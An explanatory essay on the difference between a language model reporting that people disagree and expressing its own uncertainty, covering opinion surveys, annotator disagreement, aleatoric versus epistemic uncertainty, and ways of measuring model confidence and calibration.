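# Reporting human disagreement versus expressing a model's own uncertainty

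## "People disagree" and "I am not sure": what each statement claims

When people disagree about a question, or a language model has very little information about it, the model may report that people disagree or say that it is unsure. Both answers are common, and both avoid a flat yes or no. In everyday talk, people often use them interchangeably. But the first is a claim about people's views and the second is a claim about the model's own confidence, so one can be true while the other is false.

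A model could answer the question "Did humans evolve?" with "People disagree about this" or "I am not sure." The first answer is a claim about people, which a survey can check. Pew Research Center's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* reports that in 2023 and 2024, 33% of US adults said that humans evolved and God had no role in it, 47% said that humans evolved through processes that God or a higher power guided or allowed, and 17% said that humans have existed in their present form since the beginning of time. The first answer is therefore true of American adults. The second answer is a claim about the model, so the survey can't check it. If the model assigns a probability of 99.9% to human evolution, "I am not sure" is false, however much Americans disagree. If all Americans came to accept evolution, the first answer would become false of them without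 any change in the model.

Neither answer settles whether humans evolved.

In *Hedging in discourse*, the philosopher van Elswyk considers a speaker who is asked which plant wilted and answers, "Theresa thinks the monstera wilted." This answer entails nothing about the speaker's own view, and the speaker can add "And she is right" without contradiction. But if the speaker adds nothing, the hearer will usually think the speaker is unsure too. On van Elswyk's account, speakers signal that they know something by stating it plainly, and they withhold that signal when they report someone else's weaker position instead. Similarly, "People disagree" is a report about others, but hearers easily take it as an admission that the speaker is unsure.

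Prince and colleagues gave linguists names for the two devices in 1982. Ayine's *The role of plausibility and attribution shields* (2025) applies their classification to the World Health Organization's outbreak reports. A *plausibility shield*, such as "possibly" or "might", expresses the writer's own doubt. An *attribution shield*, such as "according to his mother", assigns the claim to someone else. Writers use attribution shields to support claims as well as to distance themselves from them.

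### The basic terms

An *opinion distribution* is the share of a named group of people who give each answer to a question, like the 33%, 47% and 17% above. In machine learning, the group is often made up of *annotators*, people whom researchers pay or recruit to label examples for training or testing a model. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset in which each pair of short texts has 100 annotators' votes on how one text bears on the other. If 60 of the 100 say that the second text follows from the first, that answer has a share of 0.60.

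A *credence* is the probability that one person or model gives to a claim being true. *Verbalised confidence* is the confidence expressed in a model's output, either as a number ("about 70% sure") or as a hedge ("probably"). A model's verbalised confidence can differ from its credence, just as a person's stated confidence can.

*Calibration* is the match between probabilities and what they are supposed to track. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) traces the idea to the statistician Dawid, who used the example of a weather forecaster in 1982. Calibration to truth means that it rains on 70% of the days when the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration to people means that the model's probability for an answer equals the share of people who give that answer. Baan and colleagues argue for this second standard on tasks where annotators inherently disagree. For the claim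 that humans evolved, a model that matched American adults would give a probability of 0.80, while a well-informed model that aimed at the truth would give nearly 1.

Two more terms sort uncertainty by its origin. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from variation in the quantity being asked about, so learning more does not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty is due to missing knowledge, which more evidence or a better model could reduce. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the aleatoric kind with the question of which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. Metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all correct answers, with different likelihoods, so even a perfectly informed model should spread its probability over them.

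Papers differ in how they use "epistemic" and "aleatoric". *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) instructs an automated grader to label a wrong answer "epistemic" when its reasoning is confident and "aleatoric" when its reasoning admits doubt. By the standard definitions, a model that admits it lacks information is reporting epistemic uncertainty, so it helps to check which sense a paper is using.

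### Four combinations

Whether people agree and whether the model knows can vary independently. ("Knows" is shorthand here for giving the right answer reliably, with a high credence that the evidence supports.)

| Case | Question | What people answer | An accurate reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree and the model knows | Which hormone does a person with type 1 diabetes lack? | Insulin, without any live dispute | "Insulin." |
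| People disagree and the model has good reason to be confident | Did humans evolve? | US adults: 80% yes, 17% no | "Yes, though about one American adult in six rejects it." |
| Nobody disputes the matter but the model does not know | On what day was the researcher Adam Kalai born? | Few people know, and nobody argues about it | "I don't know." |
| Experts split and the model is unsure too | Which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct? | Researchers: 36% favour Copenhagen, 15% many worlds, the rest scatter | "Physicists disagree, and I am unsure as well." |

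The insulin question, also from Tomov and colleagues, is straightforward. On evolution, the model should base its confidence on the biological evidence, to which the 80% majority adds almost nothing. People trained to judge evidence nearly all accept evolution. *Views on evolution among the public and scientists*, an article from the US National Center for Science Education (NCSE), reports that 98% of the scientists in a 2014 survey said that humans evolved, compared with 65% of the public. A model that offered the public's split as a reason for doubt would create false balance by presenting two positions as comparably credible when the evidence strongly favours one.

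Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in the autumn. The answers vary because the model has no firm information to draw on, not because people disagree about when Kalai was born. Kalai and colleagues also explain why such gaps are predictable. Nobody can work out a birthday from a general pattern, so a model depends on having met the fact itself. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no conflicting dates.

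More than 1,100 researchers replied to a survey on quantum mechanics by the journal *Nature*, which Scientific American reprinted in July 2025 as *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*. The largest group, 36%, favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, the practical approach that many courses teach. Another 15% favoured many worlds, on which reality branches into separate universes. Just 24% believed that the interpretation they had picked was actually right, while others considered it only good enough or useful for certain purposes. So the 36% is the share who prefer Copenhagen, many of whom would not assert that it is true. A model that treated the figure as a 36% probability that Copenhagen is correct would misrepresent what most of the physicists meant.

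### Which people, how many, and about what

"People disagree" is true of nearly everything if the group is large enough. The statement is informative only when it specifies the group, the size of the split and the proposition in dispute.

A report of what people believe can change completely depending on which group it covers. Scientists and the public differ on evolution, for example, and groups of experts can also differ from each other. In the *Nature* survey, almost half of the experimental physicists chose Copenhagen, but only 20% of respondents who had done research in philosophy or quantum foundations did. Both "Physicists favour Copenhagen" and "Most specialists in the question do not favour Copenhagen" are fair reports of the same data.

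A report of disagreement also needs to specify what people disagree about. "Americans disagree about evolution" could mean that they disagree about whether it happened or about whether God had a part in it. In the 2023–24 survey, 80% of US adults accepted evolution, including 47% who said God had a part in it and 33% who said God did not. This second disagreement is much more evenly split than the first, and it concerns theology at least as much as biology.

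Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Pew Research Center (2019) describes a 2018 experiment that randomly assigned respondents to one of two forms of a question about evolution. Half were first asked whether humans evolved or had always existed in their present form, and those who accepted evolution were then asked about its cause. The other half chose from three options at once, one of which was evolution that God guided or allowed. The share who said humans had always existed in their present form was 31% with the two-step form and 18% with the single question. Pew's researchers suggest that some religious respondents accept evolution but hesitate to say so unless they can also credit God.

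That explanation does not cover every discrepancy. Gallup's *Majority Still Credits God for Humankind, but Not Creationism* reports that 37% of respondents in a May 2024 poll said God created humans in their present form within the past 10,000 years, more than double Pew's 17% from the same period. Gallup also offered evolution with God's guidance, and its creationist option is, if anything, more demanding than Pew's because it includes a date. Sampling error cannot explain the gap either. Branch's *Vast majority of Americans accept human evolution, new survey finds* gives Pew's sample as 36,908 adults and its margin of error as 0.8 percentage points. An accurate report would say that between a sixth and well over a third of American adults reject human evolution, depending on how the pollster asks.

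A model can therefore also be uncertain about the size of a disagreement. For example, it can be nearly certain that humans evolved but quite uncertain how many Americans deny it. It can also be wrong about the size of a disagreement, as people often are. In the 2014 survey, 29% of the public thought that scientists did not generally agree on human evolution.

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) measured how well six models estimate such splits by asking them to state, as percentages, how particular groups answer survey questions. The stated shares differed from the real ones by 28.8% on average in *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. On a yes-or-no question, an error of that size could turn a 79-to-21 majority into an even split. The figure may overstate the error on ordinary questions, because the researchers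 picked much of their material for being contentious.

There is also some evidence on the direction of the error. On a survey covering 66 countries and regions, Liu and colleagues found that three of the models stated shares that were flatter than the real ones, and so overstated how divided people were. When the researchers instead used the probabilities with which the models would pick each answer in a group member's place, the distribution was far too concentrated. The two methods gave different favourite answers on 37% of the questions. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, found a similar pattern in an older model, GPT-4o-mini, on 84 US policy questions. When the model gave twenty answers in the role of a group member, each group looked much too uniform. Asking directly for the group's percentages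 slightly overstated the spread, with an error about a tenth the size of the role-play's. Asking for the shares directly is the better of the two methods, though it probably overstates disagreement.

### Questions of fact, value and taste

Questions about human evolution and Kalai's birthday have correct answers regardless of what anyone thinks. Other questions may not. *QuEst* (2025), a paper on statistical estimation, uses a survey item on whether legal same-sex marriage is good or bad for American society, with five answers from "very good" to "very bad". A model can report the distribution of people's answers correctly or incorrectly. Philosophers dispute whether the item also has a correct answer, to which a model could assign a probability. Moral realists hold that value judgements can be true, in which case it makes sense to assign one a probability. Others hold that such judgements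 express attitudes, in which case there is nothing true or false to assign a probability to.

Disagreement is easier to interpret when it is about taste. One of the datasets that Liu and colleagues used records how likely 346 annotators said they were to read each of 235 books. Two annotators can give opposite answers and both be right, because each is answering about themselves. A model can predict what a given reader will say, but there is no further fact about the book for it to be unsure of.

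Liu and colleagues write that questions in opinion surveys have no single "correct" answer. That is a reasonable working rule for their purpose, but some survey questions, such as those about human evolution, do have correct answers. Many others combine facts and values. Whether something is "good for society" depends partly on effects that researchers can measure, such as how children fare, and partly on which effects a person cares about. A model can give its credences on the measurable part and report the share of people who hold each view on the rest.

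Using one number for both claims can mislead users. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to predict the majority's label for a subjective text, along with a confidence score that reflects how far annotators agreed. This is a sensible goal for such a model, but a score near 0.5 then means that people were split, and a user who knows the word "confidence" from factual questions will read it as the model's doubt about a right answer.

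The two statements call for different responses from someone making a decision. If the model lacks a fact, such as a birthday, the person can look it up in a reliable record. If experts disagree, looking it up will only turn up the same disagreement, so the person has to weigh the reasons on each side or find a course of action that works whichever side is right. If people disagree because their values differ, facts can inform the decision, but the person still has to choose. Using the wrong statement therefore leads people to the wrong response. "I am not sure" about same-sex marriage suggests that a better source could supply a missing fact, and "people disagree" about insulin would leave a patient weighing up a question that any nurse could answer.

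## When human disagreement is aleatoric uncertainty and when it is not

Disagreement between annotators is sometimes aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that no amount of learning removes. Whether it is depends on why the annotators disagree and, above all, on what the model is supposed to predict. Researchers often treat disagreement as aleatoric. If 60 people choose one answer and 40 choose another, they consider the question itself uncertain and think a model should give the first answer a probability of 0.6.

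### Why people give different answers

Annotators sometimes disagree because the item is ambiguous. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sarcastic Reddit comment that one annotator labels as amusement, another as annoyance and a third as neutral. The words support all three readings, and the annotators cannot ask the writer what they meant.

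In other cases the item is clear enough but the question is underspecified. In *natural language inference*, annotators read a premise and judge whether a hypothesis follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) reprints an item with the premise that tourist information offices can be very helpful and the hypothesis that some are very unhelpful. Of 100 annotators, 25 chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction. Strictly speaking, the premise leaves open whether any offices are unhelpful. But in conversation, "can be very helpful" hints that some are not, and asking what "follows" does not specify whether hints count.

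People who understand the item and the question in the same way can still disagree because their values differ. Two annotators may agree about what a crude joke means and whom it mocks, but disagree about whether it is offensive because they weigh free expression and hurt feelings differently.

People may also disagree because they have different evidence. A dermatologist usually judges a suspicious mole by looking at the skin, while a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 792 lesions from eight German hospitals. A panel of eight expert pathologists disagreed with the dermatologist's impression in about a third of the cases.

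Finally, people make mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) includes an inference item about Jesuits in Asia. One annotator justified the label "entailment" with a remark about a speaker who does not understand, though neither sentence mentions such a speaker. All four annotators, including the one who wrote this explanation, later reviewed it and rejected it.

Each source of disagreement has a different remedy. Context can clear up disagreement about the sarcastic comment, better instructions can do the same for the inference question, and dermatologists can look at the pathologist's slides. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and notes that project managers can generally resolve it. Disagreement that comes from a difference in values may remain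 after all of these remedies.

### Separating variation from error

Researchers in language processing long treated all disagreement as noise and kept only the label that most annotators chose. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this assumption in 2019 by having 50 crowdworkers re-label nearly 500 inference items, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues recount. The disagreement persisted, whereas if it had consisted of random slips around one right answer, collecting more labels should have made that answer stand out. In 2022 Plank introduced the name *human label variation* for differences between labels that annotators give for valid reasons.

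Persistent disagreement shows that some of the variation is real, but it doesn't show which labels are mistakes. To identify the mistakes, Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked four annotators to label 500 inference items and explain each label in a sentence, which produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same annotators reviewed all the anonymized pairs for the items they had labeled and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still thought their own explanation made sense.

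By that test, 129 of the 878 different labels across the items, or about 15%, were errors. Removing them raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It also lowered the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. So errors accounted for a good part of the disagreement, but much of it remained. These proportions would not hold for ordinary data, because the items came from ChaosNLI, which collects items that earlier annotators had disagreed on.

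A weakness of the test is that it accepts mistakes that annotators sincerely repeat and rejects defensible answers that they give up. In one item, the premise is that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that inserts can cost as much as $5. The only annotator who had chosen "contradiction" later rejected that answer, while two of the other three accepted it. Under the researchers' rule, the label is an error, but a vote among the other annotators would have kept it.

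More recent work tries to estimate the parts of disagreement statistically. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) assumes that each annotator usually reports a real reading of the text and otherwise gives a noisy answer. Suppose every attentive reader would label a message "joy", but one answer in ten is a random pick between "joy" and "surprise". The votes will split about 95 to 5, and a clear message will look slightly ambiguous. Raw disagreement therefore overstates ambiguity. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides the variation further, into the difficulty of the item, the lasting tendencies of each annotator, passing noise, and how annotators' judgements relate to one another. It also allows for both a truth that all annotators share and one that is particular to each.

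Choi tested whether logical words such as "not", "every" and "most", which change what follows from a sentence, affect how much annotators disagree. Across 3,113 items with 100 labels each, these words explained only a few percent of the differences in disagreement. Why some sentences split people so much more than others is still mostly unknown.

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2026) argue in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that developers who train models on human preferences should preserve disagreement in their datasets as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), because it reflects the plurality of human values. This is a good reason to record the distribution of opinions, but the share of people who choose an answer is not the probability that the answer is true.

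### The argument from the target

Whether a disagreement counts as aleatoric uncertainty depends on the *target*, the quantity that a probability is about. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every probability is the probability of some particular outcome.
2. Uncertainty about an outcome is aleatoric if learning everything about the case would not remove it, and epistemic otherwise.
3. The label that a randomly chosen annotator will give depends on who is chosen, even for someone who knows every annotator's opinion.
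4. A fixed fact about the case stays the same whichever annotator answers.
5. Therefore the same split in votes is aleatoric uncertainty when the target is a random annotator's label. When the target is the fixed fact, it is a sign that some annotators lack knowledge, which more evidence could supply.

The fourth premise applies only to questions with a fixed factual answer, so questions of value and meaning are harder to classify than medical ones.

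Confusing annotators' labels with the truth distorts tests of expertise. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the reference answers are highly uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. For example, if annotators split evenly on a yes-or-no question and the grader uses one randomly chosen annotator's label as the answer, an expert who knows the truth will be marked right half the time, the same as someone who guesses at random.

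This distinction can also affect training. Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (*Learning to vary*, 2025) trained two small language models on about 40 people's guesses at the next word of each passage. The training reduced the larger model's average total variation distance from the human answers from 0.81 to 0.50, close to the 0.44 between two groups of people. But it also made that model, Mistral-7B, worse at questions with a single correct answer. The other model, GPT-2, improved somewhat on such questions from a low level, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

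### Six of ten dermatologists

Suppose ten dermatologists look at a photograph of a skin lesion, and six call it malignant. A biopsy next week will show whether it is.

Suppose six of ten dermatologists call a lesion "malignant". If someone picks one of the ten at random, the probability that this dermatologist said "malignant" is exactly 0.6, and studying the lesion further cannot improve on that figure. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the dermatologist said "malignant" and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and any other forecast has a higher expected penalty.

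If six of ten dermatologists call a lesion malignant, 0.6 is only an estimate of the probability that an eleventh would agree with them. Even if only 40% of all dermatologists would call the lesion malignant, a random sample of ten would contain six or more such votes about 17% of the time. The uncertainty in this estimate is epistemic, because asking more dermatologists would reduce it.

The probability that the lesion is malignant is different, because the tissue already is or is not cancerous, and someone who knew the biopsy result could forecast it with a penalty of zero. If ten dermatologists split six to four on each of 100 lesions and 30 of the lesions turn out to be malignant, the right probability for such a lesion is 0.3. If 80 do, it is 0.8. The votes are the same in both cases, so finding the right probability also requires information about how such votes have matched biopsies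 in the past.

The share may differ from the probability because missing a melanoma is far more dangerous than removing a harmless mole, which gives doctors good reason to err on the side of suspicion. In the German study, Haggenmüller and colleagues found 168 lesions in which the dermatologist had suspected melanoma and the panel ruled it out, but only 35 with the opposite error. All of these lesions had looked suspicious enough for a biopsy, so the imbalance may be smaller among moles in general.

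A majority of very experienced doctors can also be wrong. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) showed six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, 190 images that a set of neural networks had all misclassified and 80 that the networks had all classified correctly. The dermatologists' diagnoses matched the reference label 29.6% of the time on the difficult images and 66.2% of the time on the others, and they agreed with one another less on the difficult ones. Most of the reference labels appear to rest on tissue examination. The majority diagnosis was melanoma for 64 of the difficult images, but the reference label was melanoma for only 31 of those. The researchers chose these images for their difficulty, so the figures don't describe everyday practice, but they show how disagreement and error can rise together when a photograph contains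 too little information.

The example also treats the biopsy as more reliable than it is. All eight pathologists in the German study agreed on only 53.5% of the 792 lesions, and on only 10 of the 73 that the panel finally classed as non-invasive melanomas. In 72 cases, no diagnosis got five of the eight votes. The pathologist's report and the patient's disease can therefore be different prediction targets too.

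### Measuring uncertainty in the reference answers

In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied how such disagreement affects the testing of medical AI. Their dataset had 16,225 skin cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, and they kept 1,939 of these cases for testing. Dermatologists looked at up to three photographs per case and ranked the conditions they thought possible, from a list of 419. Earlier studies had combined these rankings into a single top diagnosis for each case and graded models against it.

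Stutz and colleagues instead treated the rankings as evidence about an underlying set of probabilities for the conditions. For each case, they drew 1,000 such sets that fitted the rankings and calculated the share in which the same condition ranked first, which they called the *annotation certainty*. In one case with six dermatologists, the top condition switched between melanoma and hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels. One diagnostic model's three suggestions included hemangioma but not melanoma. Grading against hemangioma alone would have marked that list as correct, but the list contained the top condition in only 70% of the draws with one statistical model and 52% with another.

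Annotation certainty was well below 1 for at least a quarter of the test cases. A model's accuracy could differ by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable draws, enough to change which of two similar models looks better.

The researchers then asked two dermatologists to review cases with especially low certainty. The dermatologists attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to annotators' mistakes. This was an informal exercise with two people, so it is only suggestive. Stutz and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty *inherent*, and distinguish it from uncertainty caused by having few or unreliable annotators.

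More annotators reduce only the uncertainty about how opinions are distributed. The paper's appendix includes photographs that each received an average of 222 ratings for beauty, on a scale from 1 to 10. With so many ratings, it is usually clear whether the average is above 5, even though individual ratings still vary. Likewise, polling a thousand dermatologists about a certain photograph might show almost exactly how the profession would split, say 55% diagnosing hemangioma and 45% melanoma, but the patient's condition would still be in doubt. A biopsy could resolve that doubt, so the uncertainty is inherent only in diagnosing from the photograph.

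A companion paper, *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023), shows the practical effect of choosing the wrong target. The method it studies outputs a list of diagnoses long enough to contain the right label at a chosen rate. The researchers set the rate to 72% using majority labels, but the lists fell short of it by 10% on average when checked against the experts' actual opinions.

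### Harder cases

Whether disagreement about a borderline toxic comment is aleatoric depends on what the model has to predict. Stutz and colleagues applied their measure to Wikipedia discussion comments that about ten annotators each had rated for toxicity. Certainty was low for roughly half of the comments that most annotators considered toxic, though these made up only about 1% of the total. If a model has to predict whether the next reader will object, the split is aleatoric. If it has to predict whether the comment hurt the person it was addressed to, the question has an answer, which that person could supply. If it has to apply a site's rule against insults, the rule may give a clear answer that some annotators missed. Where the rule gives no answer, studying the comment further won't produce one, and the site's owners have to decide what the rule should cover.

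Vague words raise a similar problem. People may disagree about whether a man of 180 centimetres is tall even when they all know his height. Some philosophers hold that "tall" has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover, which would make the uncertainty epistemic but permanent. Many others think there is no such boundary, so the speakers aren't missing any fact. Either way, measuring him again won't settle the question, but a clothing shop can settle it for its own purposes by defining "tall" as 185 centimetres or more.

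Forecasters can agree completely and still be uncertain. If ten meteorologists all think the chance of rain is 60% and must answer yes or no, all ten should say yes, so the share of yes answers is 100% even though the probability of rain is 60%. If their estimates instead range from 30% to 90%, at least some of the spread is epistemic, because they are using different data or weather models. Sharing these might bring their estimates together at 60%, but they still would not know whether it will rain.

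On a moral question, we can't tell from the votes whether there is anything to be uncertain about besides people's answers. If 60% of people think that eating meat is wrong, a randomly chosen person will say so with a probability of 0.6. If moral realists are right, there is also a fact about whether eating meat is wrong, and disagreement about it reflects epistemic uncertainty. If they are not, 0.6 may be the only probability to estimate.

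### Is the distinction stable?

One could object that no uncertainty is aleatoric in itself, because the term describes what a predictor knows rather than the question. A coin toss is a matter of chance to a gambler, but a physicist with exact measurements of the throw could predict it. In the dermatology example, the vote of a randomly chosen dermatologist is unpredictable only until someone learns which dermatologist it is, and a biopsy removes the doubt that Stutz and colleagues call inherent.

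Which items seem uncertain depends on the predictor. Inoshita and colleagues had four language models label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times each, and compared the spread of each model's answers with the spread of the annotators'. The correlations were only 0.20 to 0.24, where 1 means that both spreads rank the comments identically. The correlation was 0.47 for a model trained on annotators' labels for this kind of comment.

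The distinction is relative but not arbitrary. Once we specify the target and the information the predictor may use, the question of how much uncertainty must remain has a definite answer. Someone who knows the ten votes can predict the vote of a randomly chosen dermatologist with at most 0.6 accuracy. Even an ideal reader of photographs might be unsure from the photograph alone whether the lesion is malignant. Adding the biopsy should remove much of that doubt. All three statements hold whether or not the universe contains any real chance. The objection does rule out calling a disagreement aleatoric without saying what the target is and what the predictor knows.

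Estimates of how much disagreement is real ambiguity and how much is error depend on assumptions that researchers cannot fully check from the labels. In the method of Stutz and colleagues, a researcher who trusts the annotators completely will get an annotation certainty of 1 for every case, barring ties. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* deliberately uses a simple model of noise, because a more flexible one could class real ambiguity as error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* offers a test of whether shared or individual truth fits a set of labels better. But annotators who all make the same mistake agree as much as annotators who are all correct, so when a question has a fixed answer, researchers need evidence besides the labels, such as a biopsy.

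## What counts as a language model's own uncertainty

"I am not sure" is a claim about the model, so checking it requires measuring how sure the model is. Researchers have four main ways to do this. They can read the probability the model gives to its next words, ask the same question many times and count the answers, ask the model how confident it is, or train a second program to predict from the model's internal activity whether the model's answer is right. Papers describe all four as the model's confidence, but they can give very different numbers for the same question.

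### The four measures

A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. This *next-word probability* is easy to interpret when the answer is a single letter, as in a multiple-choice test, but harder when the model answers in sentences. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) explain in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that a sentence can have a low probability just because there are many other ways to word the same answer. Longer sentences also tend to have lower probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the total by another number below 1.

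*Answer frequency* avoids the problem of wording. Researchers draw several answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate each group's share of the total. The result depends on how much randomness they allow. If the model always writes its most probable token, every answer will be identical and the frequency will be 100%, even if the answer is a guess.

*Verbalised confidence* is the easiest to obtain, because the researcher just asks the model for it. The prompt might contain the question, the model's answer and the word "Confidence", and the model fills in a number. In a hybrid method called P(True), the researcher asks the model whether its answer is true, then uses the next-word probability of "True" as the confidence score.

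A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Kapoor and colleagues graded models' answers to thousands of benchmark questions as right or wrong. They then trained a small neural network as a probe to predict each grade from the activations in the model's last layer, leaving the model unchanged. Probes require access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't use them on most commercial systems.

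Suppose someone asks a small model which city is the capital of Australia. With invented numbers, the four measures might come out like this:

| Measure | What the researcher does | Result for "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word probability | Reads the probability of "Canberra" as a one-word reply | 60% ("Sydney" has the other 40%) |
| Answer frequency | Lets the model reason before it answers, ten times over | 80% |
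| Verbalised confidence | Asks how sure the model is that the answer is Canberra | 95% |
| Probe | Runs a trained classifier on the activations | 70% |

All four numbers could be correct measurements. "Sydney" is a fairly likely next word because people often write it. Reasoning gives the model a chance to recall that Australia built Canberra as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne, so most attempts end with the right answer. "95%" may just be the kind of number people write after an answer about geography. The probe's 70% means that the answer was right about 70% of the time when activations in the probe's training data looked like this. Without reasoning, the answer frequency would be close to 60%, because the model would draw its one-word replies from the next-word probabilities.

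It therefore makes sense to speak of a model's credence when the measures roughly agree. When they don't, "the model is 80% sure" needs an explanation of how the 80% was measured.

It is also unclear how much of what a probe measures is specific to the model. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues suggested that models are best at judging their own answers, which would point to some self-knowledge. But Kapoor and colleagues found that capable models could learn to estimate whether other models' answers were right, without seeing inside those models. A probe may therefore partly measure how hard the question is for models in general.

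### How opinion enters next-word probabilities

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in text that people wrote. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose 60% of the writers who complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is" write "Canberra" and 40% write "Sydney". A model that gives the two words 60% and 40% has an average penalty of 0.67. A model that gives "Canberra" 99% has an average penalty of 1.85, because its penalty is so large whenever a writer writes "Sydney". No split has a lower average penalty than 60–40, so training rewards the model for reproducing the writers' error rate.

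Kapoor and colleagues make the same point about training text as a whole. Ideally, this training produces a model that reproduces the full range of the people who wrote the text, many of whom were not experts and most of whom are poor judges of their own accuracy on unfamiliar subjects. Such a model would be calibrated to people rather than to truth, so it would assign a high probability to a common false belief. A public dispute would spread the probability over several answers even if the evidence clearly favoured one. Rare or patchy information can also spread it, and the probabilities alone do not show the cause.

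Next-word probabilities don't cleanly measure the distribution of people's opinions either, because people who feel strongly about something write more about it, websites copy popular pages, and people rarely write down what everyone takes for granted. The probabilities also depend on the preceding text, so they partly reflect what sort of writer the model is imitating. "Canberra" should be much more likely to follow "The capital of Australia is" after a page from a geography textbook than after careless forum posts, because textbook writers rarely get the capital wrong.

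Models also learn to imitate the hedges in their training text. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model entirely on Classical Chinese and compared it with seven small English and Japanese models. None of the eight had been trained on human preferences. The researchers asked each model familiar and unfamiliar questions and counted how often phrases such as "not sure" or their equivalents appeared in the answers.

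The Classical Chinese model hedged in 8.3% of its answers to familiar questions and only 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what an honest speaker would do. In the classical texts, officials often open a detailed and confident answer with a formula such as "This foolish minister does not know". The model appears to have learned both the formula and the kind of question that officials answer with it. The English models, trained on web pages, hedged about 4% of the time on both kinds of question, and the largest completed a sentence about the population of Mars with "6.6 billion people". The Japanese models, trained largely on Wikipedia, where hedging is rare, almost never hedged.

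Chen and colleagues consider the Classical Chinese gap only suggestive because it rests on seven snapshots of a single training run. The comparison between languages is also loose, since the questions differed and the training texts differed in many ways besides language. But for a user who reads a hedge as a warning, the most important finding is that none of the eight models hedged significantly more when the question was unfamiliar.

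The same models did contain some information about what was familiar. Chen and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among at each step. For the Classical Chinese model, average perplexity was 31 on descriptions of real historical events and 75 on invented ones, such as an emperor ordering a general to conquer the Arab Empire. Six of the eight models had higher perplexity on the invented events, and the exceptions were the two smallest Japanese models.

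The researchers take this as evidence that the models had learned facts as well as style. They may be right, but familiar phrases could also explain part of the gap. A phrase from one of the real events appeared 40 times in the training text, while the phrase about conquering the Arab Empire never appeared. A widely repeated myth would presumably have low perplexity too, so low perplexity is weak evidence that a statement is true.

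### What later training changes

Developers usually train a model further after this first stage, often by rewarding correct answers or answers that people prefer. Rewarding correct answers discourages popular errors, but it also changes what the next-word probabilities mean. Suppose that on a large set of questions, the model's best answer is right 60% of the time and its second-best answer is right the other 40%, and each correct answer earns one point. If the model gives each answer as often as that answer is right, it will average 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points per question. If it always gives the best answer, it will average 0.60. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes nearly all the probability onto one answer, even when that answer is wrong 40% of the time.

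In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) compared how models answered multiple-choice questions before and after training to follow instructions. In most model families, the later versions put almost all their probability on a single option, so that probability was a poor indicator of whether the option was right. OpenAI had reported in 2023 that GPT-4's calibration became much worse after such training. Among models trained to reason at length before answering, the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families kept more of their probability spread out, while gpt-oss and Magistral did not. Müller and colleagues suspect that the developers' training methods explain the difference, but the developers haven't published enough detail to check.

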